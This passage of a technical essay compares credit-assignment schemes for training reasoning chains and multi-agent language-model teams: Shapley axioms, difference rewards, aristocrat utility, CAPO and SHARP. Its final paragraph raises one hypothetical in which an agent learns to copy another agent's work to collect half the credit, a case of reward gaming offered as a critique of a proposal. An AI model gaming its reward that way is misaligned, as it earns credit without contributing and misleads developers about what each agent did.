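Doron-Arad and Mossel prove a related result about an author who can reach the same goal in different ways. Suppose a programmer can build a feature on an existing library or write it from scratch. The library version is worth 1, all due to the library, and the version from scratch is worth 0.1, all due to the programmer. Under budget balance and additivity, credit for one version can't depend on the other. The dummy axiom then gives the programmer nothing for the better version and 0.1 for the worse one. The programmer would get more credit for the worse version even if it were worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the better one.

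They also show that dropping additivity removes the conflict. If everyone who could contribute to any version gets an equal share, the programmer earns 0.5 for the library version and 0.05 for the other. The programmer then earns more when the result is better, but an equal split gives very little information about who did what, much like GRPO's single multiplier for a whole response.

A reasoning model faces the same choice as the programmer whenever it can either reuse an earlier result or derive everything again. Value differences avoid the wrong incentive because the value before the choice is the same for both versions. If the model chooses each version half the time, that value is 0.55, so the better version gets +0.45 and the worse one −0.45. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only non-negative credit in a fixed table of values. Doron-Arad and Mossel point out that the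 theorem doesn't rule out using the alternatives to define the table.

### Symmetry and the core

Symmetry is the hardest axiom to defend as a property of a training signal. Dubey bases it on non-discrimination, arguing that if a facility costs the same whoever uses it, there is no basis for charging one user more than another. A chain of reasoning does provide a basis for rewarding one step more than another, because the model wrote the later step with the earlier one in its context.

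Splitting the interaction equally made updates less noisy in the earlier calculation with two independent steps, but discarding it reduced the noise more. Equal splitting also removes the effect of an arbitrary order, but that matters more for explaining a finished solution than for training.

The core is even less useful here. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) describes the choice behind it as one between opting out and cooperating. A division is in the core only if every group gets at least what it could produce on its own, and no division of the gain in the ticket chain meets that condition. The equation and the first solution produce the whole gain of 0.9 together, so they would have to get all of it, leaving nothing for the second solution. By the same reasoning, the first solution would also get nothing. Yet each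 solution is worth 0.3 alone, so each would have to get at least that much. Three companies in this position would have no stable agreement, but lines of text don't need one because they can't opt out. The model may omit a line next time, but only because an update made that line less likely.

### Payoffs that are easy to learn from

Research on large groups of learning programs offers an alternative standard. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer, two researchers at NASA, asked what each program should maximize if the developer cares only about G, a total for the whole group. They want payoffs with two properties. Payoffs are *factored* if any change that raises a program's own payoff, while the other programs stay the same, also raises G. They have high *learnability* if they depend mostly on the program's own action.

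Giving every program G as its reward is factored but hard to learn from. Wolpert and Tumer compare it to stock options, which work better in small companies because an employee of a large one can hardly see their effect on the share price. Suppose 100 programs each add 1 or 0 to G with equal probability. The standard deviation of one program's contribution is 0.5, while that of the other 99 combined is about 5.

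Their solution is to subtract something that the program can't influence:

gᵢ = G(a) − D(a₋ᵢ)

Here a is the list of all actions and a₋ᵢ is the list without program i's own. Researchers call such payoffs *difference rewards*. They are always factored, because D stays the same when program i changes its action. The *aristocrat utility* sets D to the average of G over the actions that program i might have taken, with everyone else's actions fixed:

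AUᵢ = G(a) − E[ G(a₋ᵢ, aᵢ′) ], where aᵢ′ comes from program i's own policy

With the 100 programs, this leaves each program with its own contribution minus 0.5, so the noise from the others cancels. Wolpert and Tumer show that, under some approximations, it is the difference reward with the least noise. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* adds that factored payoffs can't generally be noise-free for every program at once.

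A simpler version, the *wonderful life utility*, replaces the program's action with a fixed one. If the fixed action is to do nothing, this is leave-one-out. In earlier experiments by Wolpert and Tumer, players chose a night to visit a bar that was unpleasant when empty or crowded. Leave-one-out rewards led to better results than giving every player the total, in some cases by orders of magnitude.

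These payoffs don't have to satisfy budget balance. Suppose an answer needs two independent steps, each right half the time, and both turn out right. The aristocrat utility gives each step 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The two payoffs total 1, but the reward is only 0.75 above its average of 0.25. Giving up budget balance improves the incentives. As Gopalakrishnan and colleagues explain, leave-one-out payoffs guarantee that the best joint choice is an equilibrium, meaning no player gains by changing their own action. Shapley payoffs balance the budget and also guarantee an equilibrium, but that equilibrium may not be the best joint choice. For example, users who split the cost of network links this way can settle on a more expensive network than they need.

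However, these results assume that the other players' actions don't respond to one's own, whereas later steps in a chain of reasoning depend on earlier ones. Leave-one-out failed to penalize an error followed by a repair because it deleted the error and kept the repair, which the model had written only because of the error. The subtracted term therefore depended on the step being evaluated.

### Agents who act in turn

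*CAPO* (Deshmukh, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the aristocrat utility to agents who act in a fixed order and see all earlier actions. The subtracted term D for agent k can depend only on those earlier actions, which k can't change, so every payoff of this form is factored.

The next question is which D makes learning easiest. The signal is the difference in average payoff between two actions of agent k. D cancels from this difference, so it can affect only the noise. For any given earlier actions, the average of (R − D)² is smallest when D is the average reward from that point:

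D = E[R | a₁ … aₖ₋₁]

Subtracting this D from the reward gives the *sequential aristocrat utility*, or SeqAU. If the agents are the steps of a chain, D is the value just before step k. Averaging the payoff over everything that may follow gives

E[R | a₁ … aₖ] − E[R | a₁ … aₖ₋₁]

which is the value difference of step k. So a standard that has nothing to do with fairness leads to the same credit as the fixed-order rule from cost sharing.

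In the ticket chain, the values just before the three steps were 0.1, 0.4 and 1. With a final reward of 1, SeqAU gives the steps 0.9, 0.6 and 0. These payoffs add up to 1.5, although the chain gained only 0.9. The value differences add up to 0.9, but the derivation doesn't require payoffs to add up to the total gain.

Deshmukh and colleagues' claim that no other D achieves the same learnability is too strong. They define noise as the variation in an agent's payoff when its own action is fixed, but their proof ends by minimizing the average squared payoff. The two can differ. Suppose agent 2 usually copies agent 1, and the reward depends only on agent 2's action. Once that action is fixed, the reward doesn't vary, so subtracting a term that depends on agent 1's action can only add variation. The proof still holds for the average squared payoff, which the earlier comparison of sharing rules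 used as its measure of noise.

Their training method, CAPO, estimates this credit without scoring new actions. It treats the reward as a sum of separate contributions, fits them to the results already collected, and then samples how later agents would respond. The researchers tested it on artificial tasks in which each agent chose among four actions. The table shows how far each method fell short of the best possible reward during training, so lower is better. All methods were allowed the same number of scored trials.

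| Number of agents | CAPO | Same multiplier for all agents | Replaying alternative actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.116 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 0.115 | 0.116 | 0.255 |
| 10 | 0.102 | 0.125 | 0.273 |

Finer credit helped only in larger teams, and replaying alternatives used too much of the budget, much as sampled completions did in Singh and colleagues' test on mathematics. CAPO's estimates also got worse when the agents' contributions interacted strongly, though CAPO remained the most accurate of the four methods tested. The experiments used no language model. The fitting step relies on actions that recur, and sentences of reasoning rarely do, so the derivation of SeqAU transfers to text more easily than the algorithm does.

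### What impossibility theorems for explanations imply

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) question the axioms used to explain a model's predictions. They study methods that satisfy budget balance and a form of additivity. If the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, this additivity requires each input's share to depend only on its own function. The Shapley value and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.

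Suppose a model has one input, and its output is 0.2 at the baseline and 0.7 at the actual value. Budget balance requires the input's share to be 0.5. But the output may be rising or falling around the actual value, so a positive share doesn't mean that increasing the input would increase the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for flexible enough models, a user who sees only such shares can't be sure of doing better than random guessing on such questions. This is because changing the model's behaviour away from the actual input can produce any share, even if its behaviour near that input stays the same. In their experiments with neural networks, the Shapley value and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing.

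The proof requires inputs with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't cover steps that are either present or absent. But there is a similar gap between what a share measures and what an update needs. Suppose the chance of success is 0 with a blank line, 0.7 with the model's usual next line, and 0.5 with the line it actually wrote. Measured against the blank, the written line gets +0.5, although it is worse than usual. Over many responses, better lines would gain more, but each update would be noisier than with the value difference of −0.2 from the usual line.

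Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. For a reasoning step, that means sampling completions from just before and just after the step. The theorem is not an objection to value differences, even though they also add up to the total change in value, because they directly measure the quantity needed for the update.

### Teams of agents

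The objection that there are no claimants to treat fairly is weaker when the players are separate models. A developer can move a model from one team to another, whereas a reasoning step never joins another team, so a model's average contribution across teams is worth knowing. *Compositional RL* (2026) interprets the Shapley value as a model's expected usefulness over every coalition it might join. If different companies supply the models and expect payment, those companies are real claimants.

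In SHARP, a training method from *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), a planner divides a question into subtasks and workers use tools to solve them. The planner and workers are the same model with different prompts, so they are not separate claimants to the reward. Every update changes the parameters they share, as it does in a single chain of reasoning.

SHARP is named after Shapley credit, but it calculates a worker's credit as the reward minus the reward with that worker's part masked out. This is leave-one-out, so its justification comes from difference rewards, not Shapley's axioms. The planner gets a multiple of the workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as zero. All agents also receive the outcome reward and a reward for valid tool calls. On four benchmarks, SHARP averaged 32.6, compared with 30.8 for the best rival team method, which gives every agent the same outcome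 reward, and 27.9 for a single agent trained with GRPO. The lead over the team method is small, and the comparison doesn't show how much of it comes from the leave-one-out credit.

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose using the actual Shapley value for teams, then dividing each agent's share among its messages with the help of a judge. They haven't tested the proposal, but they expect it to prevent competition, partly because an agent that duplicates another's work would get almost no credit. However, if either of two agents could do a necessary job alone, symmetry splits the credit for it equally between them. An agent with its own parameters could therefore learn to copy the other and get half the credit.
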